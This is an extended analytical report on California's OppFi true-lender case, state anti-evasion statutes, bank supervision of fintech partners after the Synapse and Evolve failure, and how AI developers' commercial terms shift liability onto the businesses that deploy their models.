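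At the hearing in January 2026, Roberts asked the DFPI's lawyer whether the state would lose if the loans were valid at inception. The lawyer replied, "I think we'd have to concede that one." After that concession, OppFi's purchase of 95% of the receivables was no longer enough to make OppFi the lender, as it could have been under the predominant economic interest test. The purchase could help the DFPI only as evidence that FinWise had been a dummy from the start. The concession may not have hurt the DFPI's case much, since a trial judge has to follow the 1932 rule. But it let Roberts treat *Janisse* as decisive, and FinWise compared well with Gudmundsen.

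### Gudmundsen and FinWise compared

| | Gudmundsen | FinWise |
|---|---|---|
| Money for the loan | Winston's | Its own, from accounts it alone controlled |
| Title to the loan | Passed to Winston | Kept for every loan |
| Share of receivables | None | 2% to 5% |
| Fees | None | A fee based on loan volume and a servicing fee, worth over $1 million a year |
| Underwriting | None; Winston had already set the terms | Approved the criteria and checked each loan against them |
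| Marketing | No role | Approved all advertising and changes to the website |
| Audits | No role | Weekly calls, monthly review of complaints, quarterly testing, annual review of policies |
| Amount on the contract | $4,700 for a $3,055 loan | The amount the borrower received |

FinWise oversaw OppFi in detail. OppFi needed the bank's approval to change a word or two in the subject line of a customer email. When OppFi wanted to offer same-day funding, getting all the bank's approvals took about two months. FinWise also remained answerable to borrowers, the FDIC and Utah's banking regulator for the life of each loan.

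FinWise's financial stake was smaller. The average new OppLoans borrower takes out about $1,950, according to OppFi's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), and FinWise's share of that would be between $39 and $97.50. Fees of $1 million would be less than 0.4% of the roughly $281 million that FinWise lent through OppFi's platform in 2025, which was 31.3% of the platform's $899.3 million total.

Roberts also gave weight to the fact that FinWise bore the whole risk of loss until it sold the receivables. But OppFi's partner banks typically hold a loan for only two or three days, which is hardly long enough for a borrower to miss a payment on an 11-month loan. The bank's main risks then would be a fraudulent application or OppFi's failure to buy. OppFi says in the annual report that it may have to indemnify its partner banks for fraud losses, and its subsidiary OppWin posted collateral to back the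 promise to buy. But the collateral was usually millions of dollars less than FinWise had to fund, so the bank was exposed if OppFi ran out of money.

None of this matters much under the dummy-lender test. A bank that uses its own money, keeps a few per cent and employs people to review the programme is very different from Gudmundsen, who had no stake and made no decisions.

### The regulator's evidence, and the FICO footnote

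To get a trial, the DFPI only had to show a genuine dispute over a material fact. It first pointed to the original sale agreement between OppFi and FinWise, which let OppFi buy 100% of the receivables and did not require FinWise to keep any. That version was in force for roughly the programme's first 18 months. Roberts answered that California's usury limits don't restrict the sale of loans, and he relied on the FDIC's valid-when-made rule. He also cited a federal appeals court decision from 2000 that protected a bank that had agreed in advance to sell all its receivables to a non-bank.

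This is a good answer to whether a bank's loan stays lawful after a sale, but a weaker one to the DFPI's claim that the bank never made the loan. The dates support a better reply, which Roberts did not use. FinWise began lending through OppFi in January 2018, so the 18 months ended around the middle of 2019. California's cap took effect in January 2020, when FinWise was already keeping a share.

The DFPI next pointed out that OppFi and its creditors could force FinWise to hand over title to the loans, and that FinWise did not have to lend if OppFi let the collateral account run low. Roberts called the transfer hypothetical because FinWise had kept title throughout. The account secured OppFi's promise to buy, and the DFPI had no evidence that any money from it had gone to borrowers.

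The dispute over underwriting is the part of the case most relevant to other industries. OppFi owned the model that scored applicants and did not share it with FinWise. In filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, OppFi had told investors that banks made the loans "based on criteria provided by OppFi-LLC" and that 82% of underwriting decisions were automated. The DFPI argued that OppFi controlled the lending because it wrote the rules and its software applied them.

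Roberts replied that the source of the criteria did not matter, because FinWise approved them and could refuse any change. FinWise's former chief risk officer, Susan Musgrove, had testified that the bank ran each loan through a filter and rejected those that did not fit. Roberts concluded that this disproved the DFPI's claim that FinWise was a rubber stamp.

In a footnote, Roberts compared OppFi's model to FICO credit scores, which many American banks use when deciding whether to lend. The Fair Isaac Corporation owns the scoring algorithms and the trademark, but nobody thinks it makes the loans. By the same logic, OppFi's ownership of its model did not undermine FinWise's position as the lender. Roberts went further and held that the ownership was legally irrelevant, because it did not tend to prove or disprove that FinWise approved the criteria and controlled the decision to lend.

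The footnote is right that owning a model a lender uses does not make the owner a lender, and the same could be said of an AI developer whose model another company uses. But OppFi also advertises the loans, collects the payments and buys 95% of the receivables, and Fair Isaac does none of these things. The comparison therefore rebuts one piece of the DFPI's evidence, taken by itself. It does not show that a company that owns the model and does all those other things is merely a supplier.

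Musgrove's evidence was also more mixed than Roberts's summary of it. She said the bank received its data from OppFi, and both the bank and its partner had approved the criteria. Checking OppFi's data against criteria that OppFi had proposed is a real but limited control. A judge considering summary judgment must draw reasonable inferences in favour of the opposing side, so another judge might have sent this question to trial.

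Finally, the DFPI relied on the brand. Borrowers applied for an "OppLoan" on OppFi's website, and other banks made loans under the same name in other states. Roberts found this did not show that FinWise was a sham, because its contract let it reject any advertisement, and banks commonly hire other companies to do their marketing.

### The same facts in Illinois and Washington

Some courts use a broader totality-of-the-circumstances test. A judge weighs everything about the programme, including who designed it, who runs it, who bears the risk and who would pay if it were found unlawful, and no single fact has to be decisive. Evidence that Roberts set aside, such as OppFi's brand and its ownership of the model, would carry some weight under this test, and so would FinWise's audits.

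California's legislature has adopted neither this test nor the predominant economic interest test. Illinois has written both into its lending law, along with a third. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *No evasion*, a company that claims to be only a bank's agent or service provider still counts as the lender if the loan exceeds the state's cap and any one of the three tests is met. The Washington State Legislature's *Application of chapter* contains two of the three.

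| When the non-bank counts as the lender | Illinois | Washington | OppFi's facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| It holds the predominant economic interest, directly or indirectly | Yes | Yes | Met |
| It markets or arranges the loan and has a right or duty to buy it or a share of it | Yes | No | Met |
| All the circumstances point to it as the lender, and the deal is structured to evade the law | Yes, with three listed circumstances | Yes, with none listed | Arguable |

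The predominant interest test is the easiest route to apply. OppFi's subsidiary bought between 95% and 98% of the receivables, and OppFi can't avoid the test by arguing that the subsidiary was the buyer, because the test includes the word "indirectly." OppFi's net charge-offs (debts it gave up on, minus later recoveries) were 49.4% of its average receivables in 2025, but it still made $146.2 million in profit from loans that banks had made.

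Illinois treats a company that arranges loans and then buys them as the lender, whatever percentage it buys. OppFi met this test because it marketed the loans and had agreed to buy the receivables. Keeping 51% of each loan would protect a bank's partner under the predominant interest test, but not under this one. Washington has no such provision, so its regulator would have to rely on the circumstances as a whole.

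The three circumstances that Illinois lists produce a mixed result for OppFi:

- **Protecting the bank from costs or risks.** OppFi's possible duty to cover fraud losses probably counts, since the statute refers to "any costs or risks related to the loan". It is much narrower than CashCall's promise to cover Western Sky for all legal and regulatory action.
- **Predominantly designing, controlling or operating the programme.** OppFi says in its annual report that it manages customer acquisition, underwriting and servicing for the banks, and that its own score determines the exact terms an applicant gets. It also says the banks generally keep approval rights over every part of the programme. Roberts would probably say that FinWise had control, but "designs" and "operates" are alternatives to "controls" in the statute, and OppFi seems to have done most of both.
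- **Lending directly in other states while acting as a bank's agent.** This would probably not apply to recent loans, since banks made all the loans on OppFi's platform in 2024 and 2025. It could apply to older ones.

Illinois and Washington also require that the structure be meant to evade the law, and OppFi's statements to investors would help a regulator show that it was. In its annual report, OppFi calls the economic difference between lending through banks and lending directly "immaterial", and attributes it to a minimal programme fee and higher compliance costs. OppFi says it moved to the bank model because its partners operate under federal law, which lets them lend nationally on the basis of their home state. Lending through banks therefore costs OppFi slightly more but gives it access to their legal position, which looks like liability arbitrage on the working test. OppFi could reply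 that Congress created the banks' power to export rates, and that using a federal power openly is not evasion.

Washington's statute also requires anyone who claims an exemption, or claims that federal law overrides the statute, to prove it. The DFPI lost in Los Angeles because it produced too little evidence that FinWise was not the lender. In Washington, OppFi would have to prove that the bank's exemption covered it. The provision on disguised lenders applies only to loans made on or after 6 June 2024 and to older loans that the parties changed after that date.

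Both statutes also avoid some of the problems with applying the predominant interest test to ordinary loan sales. They treat a non-bank as the lender only when the loan's rate is above the state's cap, so an investor who buys a mortgage at an ordinary rate is not treated as the lender.

So OppFi would probably lose on the wording of either statute, but it could still argue that section 27 overrides them. Roberts wrote that ceasing to treat a bank as the true lender because it had sold its loans "may stand as an obstacle" to what Congress intended. But he was interpreting California law, and an Illinois or Washington court would not have to agree with him.

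### Colorado's fixed conditions

By then Colorado had tried a different approach. In 2017 it sued two online lenders, Avant and Marlette Funding, which made loans through WebBank of Utah and Cross River Bank of New Jersey. In June 2020 a Denver judge ruled that a non-bank could not use Cross River's right to export interest rates after buying its loans. That August the state settled with both lenders and both banks. The settlement set conditions under which a programme could operate in Colorado without the state claiming that the non-bank was the true lender.

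The annual rate could not exceed 36%. The bank had to fund the loans itself, approve the credit model and oversee the marketing, and the non-bank needed a Colorado licence for certain activities. Broadly, a bank could not commit in advance to sell more than 49% of the economic interest in its loans, although it could sell more if it had made no commitment.

The rule on commitments separates an ordinary loan sale from a rent-a-bank deal according to whether the bank was free to keep the loan. FinWise's programme would have met the conditions on funding and oversight, but not the one on price, and its arrangement to sell at least 95% would have broken the rule on commitments.

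Fixed conditions let a company know whether it complies before it lends, rather than years later when a judge applies a test. But companies can design a programme that only just meets each condition. A bank that committed to sell 49% might still leave its partner to run everything. Colorado's price cap limits the harm this could do to borrowers, so the other conditions do not have to be perfect. The settlement bound only the companies that signed it, whereas the Illinois and Washington statutes apply to everyone.

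### Did the California court get it right?

Arthur Wilmarth, a professor emeritus of law, argues that the court never properly engaged with the predominant economic interest test. He thinks OppFi's 95% share suggests it was the real lender, and worries that such arrangements undermine state usury laws. *True Lender Doctrine Back in the Spotlight* (2026), by the law firm Ballard Spahr, summarizes the podcast debate on the tentative ruling in which he made these points.

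A critic could go further using only California law. OppFi had agreed to buy the receivables before the loans were made, so its commitment already existed at each loan's inception and was not a "subsequent event". Winston's plan to take the note was likewise part of the evidence that Gudmundsen was a dummy. On this view, Roberts was right to ask about the moment of lending but left out one of the most important facts about it. A judge in the same case had also said in 2022 that identifying the lender required a close look at the facts, which is a reason to hold a trial.

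Ron Vaske, a Ballard Spahr lawyer who advises banks and their partners, defends the ruling in the same debate. FinWise was the named lender, supplied the money and was legally responsible to borrowers, and he doesn't think how two companies later divide the profits should change who the lender was. Orrick, which represented OppFi, adds in *OppFi Secures Major Victory Upholding Fintech Bank Partnership Model* (2026) that the decision protects the market in which banks sell their loans.

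The defenders' best argument is probably about who should make the rules. OppFi told the court that when California's legislature passed the cap, it acknowledged that the law did not apply to non-banks that partner with banks. If so, lawmakers knew about the gap and left it open, while Illinois and Washington chose to close theirs. OppFi also argued that the DFPI had adopted its true-lender doctrine without the public notice and comment that California requires for new regulations. Roberts dismissed that claim as moot once OppFi had won, so Business Law Today's *California Court Finalizes Summary Judgment in Favor of OppFi* treats it as an open question whether the DFPI could lawfully use the doctrine.

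The ruling seems a fair application of the dummy-lender test, although the questions about underwriting and the advance commitment might have justified a trial. The test is poorly suited to finding liability arbitrage. It was made for a man who signed a false note and did nothing else, and a company can pass it by paying a bank to keep a small share and do real compliance work. That work has some value for borrowers, because someone other than OppFi reads the complaints, but it doesn't limit the price of the loan, as the cap was meant to do.

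### The appeal

The DFPI filed its notice of appeal on 21 July 2026, and the case is now before California's Second Appellate District. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *California DFPI Appeals Trial Court Decision Rejecting Its True Lender Theory* (2026), the appeal will probably raise whether California has a true-lender doctrine without a statute, and whether OppFi's 95% purchase matters. The trial court's decision does not bind other California courts, but a published appellate decision would have much more authority.

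The appeal court could also decide the case on grounds that Roberts did not reach. OppFi had argued that California's lending law exempts banks outright, and that OppFi was not a "finance lender" because it had not funded the loans. If the court accepted either argument, a future regulator might be unable to argue that the bank was the lender in name only, even with better evidence than the DFPI had. If the court sent the case back for trial, the DFPI would still have to prove that FinWise was a sham lender, unless the court also replaced that test.

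In *The True Lender Doctrine and the OppFi Decision*, Creelan, Ross and colleagues (2026) call the decision the most detailed judicial framework so far for assessing these partnerships, but consider its reach beyond California an open question.

Buying BNC Bank, which has a national charter, would have made the dispute irrelevant for OppFi, because it would no longer have needed a partner bank. Consumer groups warned that the purchase would let OppFi lend at 195% in all 50 states. OppFi dropped the plan in November 2026, according to *OppFi Becomes Second Predatory Lender to Abandon National Bank Bid* (Rouzer, 2026), written for the National Consumer Law Center, which had opposed the plan. Another high-cost lender, Enova, had abandoned a similar purchase in September. OppFi therefore still depends on other companies' banks, and on courts accepting that those banks are the lenders.

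## What happened when regulators made banks answer for their partners?

Bank supervisors can deal with a partnership like OppFi's with FinWise without deciding who the real lender is. They hold the licensed bank responsible for everything done under its charter, including its partners' work, and watch how the bank responds to problems. If OppFi misled a borrower about a FinWise loan, the FDIC could take the matter up with FinWise, which couldn't excuse itself by saying that OppFi wrote the advertisement. A true-lender lawsuit, by contrast, tries to move responsibility to the non-bank.

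Supervision does not help a borrower who objects to the price. Utah has no interest-rate cap, so a supervisor could find FinWise's oversight excellent while the borrower still paid 160%. Supervision may even help the non-bank in court, because a bank that satisfies the FDIC also collects evidence that it is not a dummy lender. Judge Roberts gave weight to FinWise's audits, complaint reviews and approval of OppFi's emails, and supervisors press banks to do much the same things.

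### The 2023 guidance

In June 2023, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC issued joint guidance on managing the risks of third-party relationships. Federal Reserve governor Michelle Bowman refused to support it because of the burden on small banks, while another governor endorsed it, according to regreport.info's *Guidance for risk management in third party relationships issued by agencies* (2023).

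Under the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, a bank has the same duty to operate safely and obey the law whether its own staff or another company does the work. The guidance is not binding, but the duty is law, and supervisors can enforce it with orders. The bank owes this duty to its supervisor, and the guidance gives customers no new right to sue.

Most of the text lists what a bank "typically considers" when it takes on a partner. Before signing, the bank looks at the partner's finances, complaints record, insurance and reliance on subcontractors. In the contract, it seeks the right to audit the partner, access to its own data, notice of any subcontracting, an indemnity, and a plan for moving accounts and data elsewhere if the partner goes bankrupt. It also checks whether any limit on the indemnity is in proportion to what the bank could lose. It then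 monitors the partner for as long as the relationship lasts, and more closely where a failure would significantly affect customers.

The agencies knew that some partners would refuse to give banks the information they wanted, and their advice for such cases is sensible for a bank with alternatives. The bank is supposed to record the gap, add its own checks or consider another supplier. If it has little bargaining power, it has to decide whether it can accept the remaining risk.

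### How Synapse lost track of the money

Synapse Financial Technologies was a middleman between several banks and about 100 fintech platforms, mostly apps that offered accounts and cards without being banks. An app signed up with Synapse, which connected it to a bank.

When a customer put $1,000 into one of these apps, the money typically went into a pooled account at a partner bank, along with the money of thousands of others. The bank's books showed one large balance. Synapse kept the ledger of how much belonged to each person, and it spread customers' money across more than one bank. The app showed the customer a balance of $1,000, and as long as the ledger was right, the customer had no reason to think about who kept it.

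Synapse filed for bankruptcy on 22 April 2024. In May the arrangement for sharing its records with the banks broke down. Without a reliable list of owners, a bank that paid one customer might be using another's money, so customers were locked out of their accounts. On 24 May the bankruptcy court appointed Jelena McWilliams, a former chair of the FDIC, as trustee.

The trustee then had to work out who owned what. The ledgers of Synapse, Evolve Bank & Trust and some of the apps, including Yotta, showed different totals for how much money there should be, according to Protos' *Federal Reserve issues enforcement action against Evolve Bank*. Customers were owed an estimated $65 million to $95 million more than the banks held. Deposit insurance did not cover the gap because it pays out only when a bank fails, and none had.

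A simplified case with two banks shows how the shortfall could go unnoticed. Suppose customers' balances in the apps total $100 million. The middleman gives Bank A a list of customer balances totaling $60 million and Bank B a list totaling $25 million, and each bank holds exactly the amount on its list. Both banks could check their lists every night and find nothing wrong, although $15 million of customers' money is on neither list. Finding the gap requires both lists and the apps' records, and only the middleman has all of them.

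### The order against Evolve

Evolve, a state-chartered bank in West Memphis, Arkansas, was one of Synapse's main partners and ran its fintech business through its Open Banking Division. In August 2023, eight months before Synapse's bankruptcy, examiners reported weaknesses in how Evolve managed that division. In January 2024, they reported further problems with its money-laundering controls. Examination reports are confidential, so neither the apps' customers nor the other partner banks could have learned of these findings.

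The public order took effect on 11 June 2024, seven weeks after the bankruptcy filing. The Federal Reserve (2024) announced that Evolve had engaged in unsafe and unsound banking practices, in part because it lacked an effective way to manage the risks of its partnerships. Evolve agreed to the terms in a consent order, giving up its right to a hearing and to court review. PYMNTS's *Evolve Was Served a Cease-and-Desist Order* described the order as independent of the Synapse bankruptcy, and the order does not name Synapse.

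Thirteen of the 29 paragraphs in the Federal Reserve's *Cease and Desist Order Issued Upon Consent* required Evolve or its parent company to submit written plans, policies or similar documents acceptable to the supervisors, usually within 60 or 90 days. One plan had to specify whether the bank or the partner keeps the ledger and the sub-ledger (the breakdown of a pooled account by customer), and what happens to those records if business breaks down. Another had to cover how partners handle customers' complaints and report them to the bank. Outside consultants had to review Evolve's compliance with consumer law and check its partners' wire transfers from April to September 2023 for suspicious activity that Evolve had failed to report.

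Some restrictions took effect immediately. Evolve needed written approval from the Federal Reserve and the Arkansas State Bank Department before taking on a new fintech partner or offering a new product to an existing one. It also needed permission to pay dividends or borrow.

Two other terms address Evolve's dependence on its fintech partners. It had to find more of its funding outside the Open Banking Division, and before dropping a partner it had to show its supervisors how the exit would affect its access to cash. The partners brought in deposits, and a bank that relies on those deposits cannot easily threaten to end the partnerships. Evolve was legally responsible for its partners, but they probably had some bargaining power over it.

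The order imposed no fine, required no payment to customers, and assigned tasks only to the bank and its parent company. This is normal for a supervisory order, which is meant to fix problems at the bank, but the people locked out of their accounts did not benefit from it directly.

### Which agency supervised Synapse?

Synapse had no bank charter, and no agency supervised it the way the Federal Reserve supervised Evolve. A brokerage subsidiary answered to securities regulators, but nobody had the job of checking the whole ledger. Of the three banks named in the later court judgment, the Federal Reserve supervised Evolve, the FDIC supervised Lineage Bank, and the OCC supervised AMG National Trust Bank, so each agency could see one of the pools.

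The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets supervisors examine companies that do work for banks, but there is no public sign that any of them used it to examine Synapse. The CFPB also had power over Synapse as a "service provider", a category in federal consumer law that includes companies that help design, operate or maintain a financial product, or that process its transactions. The category excludes suppliers of generic business support and sellers of advertising space, so an AI developer might ask whether it would be included. The CFPB used this power against Synapse only after the money was missing.

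### The $1 penalty

The CFPB sued Synapse in the U.S. Bankruptcy Court on 21 August 2025, and the court's *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order* (2025) followed three weeks later. Synapse, through its trustee, neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The judgment permanently barred the company from the deposit and payments business, forbade it to sell customers' information, and imposed a $1 penalty, which ranked with the claims of Synapse's other unsecured creditors.

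The penalty was only $1 because Synapse had no money worth pursuing, and $1 was enough to make its victims eligible for compensation from the CFPB's Civil Penalty Fund. The CFPB could then provide them with about $46 million. The agency pays the penalties it collects into this fund and can use it to compensate people harmed by violations that led to a penalty.

The judgment also defined each customer's loss as the balance at the app on 17 May 2024, minus whatever the three banks have since paid out, plus interest for the delay. Suppose a customer had a $10,000 balance and a bank paid her $7,000 exactly a year later, leaving a $3,000 shortfall. At an assumed rate of 4%, interest comes to $159 on the shortfall up to the date of the judgment and $280 on the $7,000 she waited a year for, so her total loss is $3,439. People who eventually recovered everything also count as harmed, because they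 went without their money in the meantime.

If the estimated shortfall was right, $46 million would cover between 48% and 71% of it. That is a good result for the customers compared with what they could have recovered from a bankrupt company. But the money comes from fines that other companies paid for unrelated violations, not from Synapse or the banks. AI has no similar fund, so a person harmed by an insolvent deployer could not expect the same compensation.

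### Could Evolve have prevented it?

One can read the Synapse episode as Evolve failing to do what the guidance already described. The 2023 text covered access to data, the bankruptcy of a partner and, though not by name, ledger-keeping by outsiders. A bank that insisted on its own daily copy of the customer records would have been far better placed in May 2024. Examiners had found Evolve's oversight inadequate the previous summer, so on this reading the guidance was sound and both the bank and its supervisors acted too slowly.

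That view has considerable merit, but the two-bank example above suggests a limit. Even if Evolve had demanded better records of its own pool, it would still have needed the other banks' records to know whether the pools together matched what the apps showed, and no contract gave it those records. A strict bank also had to consider that Synapse might move its customers to a less demanding one.

Making Evolve answerable for its partner, Synapse, gave it a reason to examine Synapse but not the means to do so. Putting responsibility on one visible company works when that company can see what the others do and stop them, as FinWise could when it held the loans and approved the advertising. It works much less well when that company depends on the others for both its information and its income. The same caution applies to proposals to make one company in an AI chain answer for the rest, since a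 deployer that rents a model often knows less about it than Evolve knew about Synapse.

### What the banks say

Banks generally accept that they answer for their partners, but they object to how far the duty extends and how examiners apply it. The fullest statement of their case is *Third Party Risk Management* (2026), which the Consumer Bankers Association wrote with three other trade groups after a roundtable with banks, officials and suppliers, including JPMorgan Chase, Fiserv and Anthropic. Participants spoke anonymously, and most came from banks or companies that sell to them, so the paper is better evidence of what the industry finds burdensome than of how large the burden is.

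According to the paper, examiners often treat the guidance as a checklist, and some banks feel they have to spend as much effort on a minor supplier as on a critical one. The trade groups attribute this to examiners' incentives, which they say further training won't change. An examiner who demands too much paperwork faces almost no consequences, while one who misses a real danger risks serious professional trouble. The argument is plausible, although one would want an examiner reviewing Synapse's ledger to have those same incentives.

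The paper's second complaint is about bargaining power. Large cloud companies and AI developers can refuse to hand over test results or performance data, and a bank can't credibly threaten to leave when there are few alternatives. The trade groups ask supervisors not to criticise banks for failing to obtain information that isn't available at any price. They also want the agencies to act directly when a critical supplier won't cooperate, for example by using the Bank Service Company Act.

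Small banks have a similar problem with core providers, the companies that run their basic account software. PYMNTS's *Community Banks' Biggest Third-Party Risk Is the Vendor They Can't Replace* (2026) points to exit fees and opaque pricing, which can make a bank's plan for leaving a supplier worthless in practice. Regulators acknowledged part of the problem in September, saying that core providers sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt banks' checks on them (Campbell, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*, 2026).

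Finally, the trade groups want a bank's direct duty to cover only the companies it has contracts with. The bank would check how its supplier manages subcontractors but would not have to supervise the subcontractors itself. A bank that buys an app built on another company's foundation model would assess the app's maker, and the maker would have to assess the model's developer. This limit is reasonable on cost grounds, and it would not have excused Evolve, whose problem was with a direct partner. But the more companies there are between the bank and the developer, the more the arrangement relies on each of them asking good questions and getting honest answers.

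### The change of direction in 2026

In May 2026 the president signed an executive order, *Integrating Financial Technology Innovation Into Regulatory Frameworks*, which told federal agencies to remove regulatory and supervisory barriers to fintech companies. By then Bowman, who had opposed the 2023 guidance, was the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision.

On 27 August the OCC and the FDIC adopted a rule that defines an "unsafe or unsound practice" and sets standards for matters requiring attention, the formal criticisms that a bank must fix. PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026) calls this a higher bar for supervisors. The rule does not bind the Federal Reserve, which supervised Evolve, but the Fed has also been steering its examiners towards material financial risks and away from process errors. An unclear division of ledger duties can look like a process error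 until money goes missing. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has urged regulators to drop the new limits, warning that they could hinder oversight as AI-enabled risks grow, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

On 11 September, the three bank regulators and the National Credit Union Administration proposed a replacement for the 2023 guidance. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) compares the two texts.

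| | 2023 guidance | September 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for partners' regulated banking work | Stays with the bank | Stays with the bank |
| Partners that need the closest oversight | Those whose failure could expose the bank to significant risk, significantly affect its customers or significantly affect its finances | Those whose disruption could cause a non-trivial breach of law or material harm to the bank's finances |
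| List of all partners | Expected | May be useful; optional for low-risk partners |
| Contracts and monitoring | Long lists of factors to consider | General principles, without the lists |
| Examiners' attitude to the bank's own risk assessment | No special deference | Consideration for the bank's "reasonable judgment" |

The first row matters most for the comparison with AI. Even an administration eager to help fintech companies has left banks responsible for their fintech partners, and Morrison Foerster warns the companies not to expect easier treatment from those banks.

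The second row might matter more to customers, because harm to them is no longer listed as a separate reason for closer oversight. Synapse's failure mainly hurt the apps' customers, and the shortfall never obviously threatened the solvency of every bank involved. A bank would probably still classify a partner like Synapse as higher-risk, but it would have to do so indirectly, by reasoning that losing track of people's deposits is likely to break some law.

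The proposal gives the trade groups only part of what they asked for. They wanted examiners to stop using the guidance as a checklist, but they also wanted the agencies to keep its detail. The agencies addressed the first request by proposing to remove most of that detail. A bank that asks a cloud company for audit rights can currently point to a passage about them in the guidance, and banks at the roundtable said this gave them leverage, including with AI companies.

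Certification might replace some of that leverage. The FDIC wants to set up an independent standards body that would certify whether a bank's suppliers meet federal guidelines, according to Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026). One thorough inspection could serve hundreds of banks, which would help with the cost. It could also have caught a problem like Synapse's if inspectors could see every bank's records. However, a supplier certified in January could still have an inaccurate ledger by May.

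The agencies have extended the comment deadline from 16 November to 16 December 2026 and plan to rescind the 2023 guidance once the new text is final, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

### AI models bought from a vendor

Banks have long had separate guidance on models, the quantitative tools they use for jobs such as scoring borrowers and detecting fraud. Under the version that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in 2011, a bank had to apply the same principles to models it bought as to models it built. It was supposed to ask the vendor for evidence of how the model worked and how it had performed in testing, check the results on its own customers, and plan for the vendor withdrawing the model. This is about the closest thing in American regulation to a general rule for AI bought from a supplier,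 and it makes the buyer responsible for understanding the model.

The agencies revised this guidance in April 2026 and excluded generative AI, such as the language models behind chatbots, and AI agents. Banks therefore have specific guidance on how to test a conventional credit score they buy, but only the general third-party guidance for a chatbot built on a foundation model. One participant at the Consumer Bankers Association's roundtable cited the exclusion as the kind of change that could weaken banks' oversight of their suppliers.

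There is a case for the exclusion. The 2011 approach assumed that a model would stay the same long enough for someone to test it, but the trade groups observe that AI models change continuously, behave differently in different settings and are hard to explain, even for a vendor acting in good faith. Testing such a model the old way could produce a lot of documentation that explains little. The trade groups propose putting more effort into monitoring after launch and into what they call circuit breakers, such as the ability to isolate a failing system and switch to another supplier or to manual work. A deployer could do much of that without knowing how the model works inside, though it would still need a second supplier to switch to.

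## How do AI contracts and partnerships move liability downstream?

Most deployers that rent a model accept the developer's standard contract. Under it, the customer must check the model's output and bear much of the cost of lawsuits over it, while the developer can still monitor, change or withdraw the model. The main exception is intellectual property claims, chiefly over copyright, from which developers promise to protect paying customers.

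### What three developers' terms require

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* govern businesses that build on its Claude models. The OpenAI agreement compared here dates from May 2025, and OpenAI replaced it on 1 January 2026. The new version has the same intellectual property indemnity and twelve-month damages cap, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, but a language model wrote its summary. Customers of Google's Gemini models accept both the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) and Google's general API terms. The clauses from the general terms come from the 2020 version (Google, 2020), which Google (2021) revised.

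| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the output | Customer alone | Customer, who also decides whether a human should review it | Customer, who also chooses the safety settings |
| Customer indemnifies developer for claims over | Its application, its content, any breach of the agreement | Its inputs and data, use that breaks Anthropic's rules | Misuse, breach of the terms, any data that it or its users send |
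| Developer indemnifies customer for claims over | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Nothing in these terms |
| Cap on the developer's other liability | 12 months' payments | 12 months' fees | 6 months' payments |
| What the developer may monitor | Content, to enforce its policies and prevent abuse | Customer's identity and use, through requests for information | Use of the API; it logs prompts and replies for a limited time |
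| When the developer may cut access | Breach, legal requirement or security emergency | Suspected breach; otherwise 30 days' notice, with no reason needed | Any time, for any reason |

The OpenAI and Anthropic liability caps protect both sides, but they don't apply to indemnities, and each side's indemnity covers different harms. The developer's protects the customer when a publisher sues over copied text, while the customer's can protect the developer when a patient sues over a missing allergy. Under OpenAI's wording, the customer covers any claim related to its application, with no exception for a fault in the model. Anthropic's clause is narrower. It would cover the allergy claim only if the app had broken Anthropic's rules or the claim related to the customer's inputs, though the recording of the doctor's visit is an input. It also excuses the customer to the extent that the claim arises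 from Anthropic's violation of law.

Anthropic's customers must also warn their users that factual statements in the output may be false and need independent checking. In the medical app, that warning goes to the doctor but not to the patient, who would suffer from the error.

OpenAI lets its users build customised versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, and share them. The builder may be a hobbyist who wrote a paragraph of instructions. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make the builder solely responsible, as between the builder and OpenAI, for output based on those instructions. The GPT runs on OpenAI's servers, inside OpenAI's product, and OpenAI can remove it at any time without notice.

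Developers have been more generous about copyright. Google Cloud promises to cover claims over its training data and the output of its listed paid services, and Anthropic's indemnity also covers training data. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* notes that such protection generally excludes free versions. OpenAI withdraws its protection if the customer ignored a safety feature, modified the output or had no right to the files it used for fine-tuning. The exclusions in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* also apply to models fine-tuned on data the customer had no right to use.

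It makes sense for developers to carry the copyright risk, since they chose the training data and their customers can't inspect it. But customers also can't inspect a model's tendency to drop details from long recordings, and the contracts leave that risk with customers. So the terms don't consistently assign each risk to the company that knows most about it. A likely explanation is that business customers worried about copyright early and developers competed to reassure them.

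### The patient never signed

Suppose the missing allergy leads to a severe reaction and the patient proves $2 million in damages. The app's maker paid the developer $60,000 over the previous year.

If the patient sues the maker and wins, the maker owes $2 million. The maker can try to recover some of this from the developer, but the cap limits recovery to $60,000 under OpenAI's or Anthropic's terms and about $30,000 under Google's. It would also have to overcome the "as is" clauses in all three companies' terms.

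The patient could sue the developer instead, and the cap would not limit that claim because a contract between companies does not bind an outsider who never agreed to it. Whether the developer owes the patient anything depends on tort and product liability law. If a court ordered the developer to pay the $2 million, the developer could demand all of it from the maker, provided the maker's indemnity covered the claim.

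The contracts therefore decide which company bears the loss when both can pay. If the maker has only $100,000, the developer recovers that much and bears the remaining $1.9 million. The patient goes unpaid only if the maker has no money and the law gives no claim against the developer. A developer has little reason to check whether its customers are solvent unless it expects courts to hold it liable.

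An indemnity is worth only what the customer or its insurer can pay. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced clauses for January 2026 that remove general liability cover for harm from generative AI. Because insurers can choose whether to use them, the wording alone doesn't show how many deployers have lost cover. The Anthropic and Google terms don't require customers to hold insurance. A bank following the 2023 guidance would look at a partner's finances and insurance before signing.

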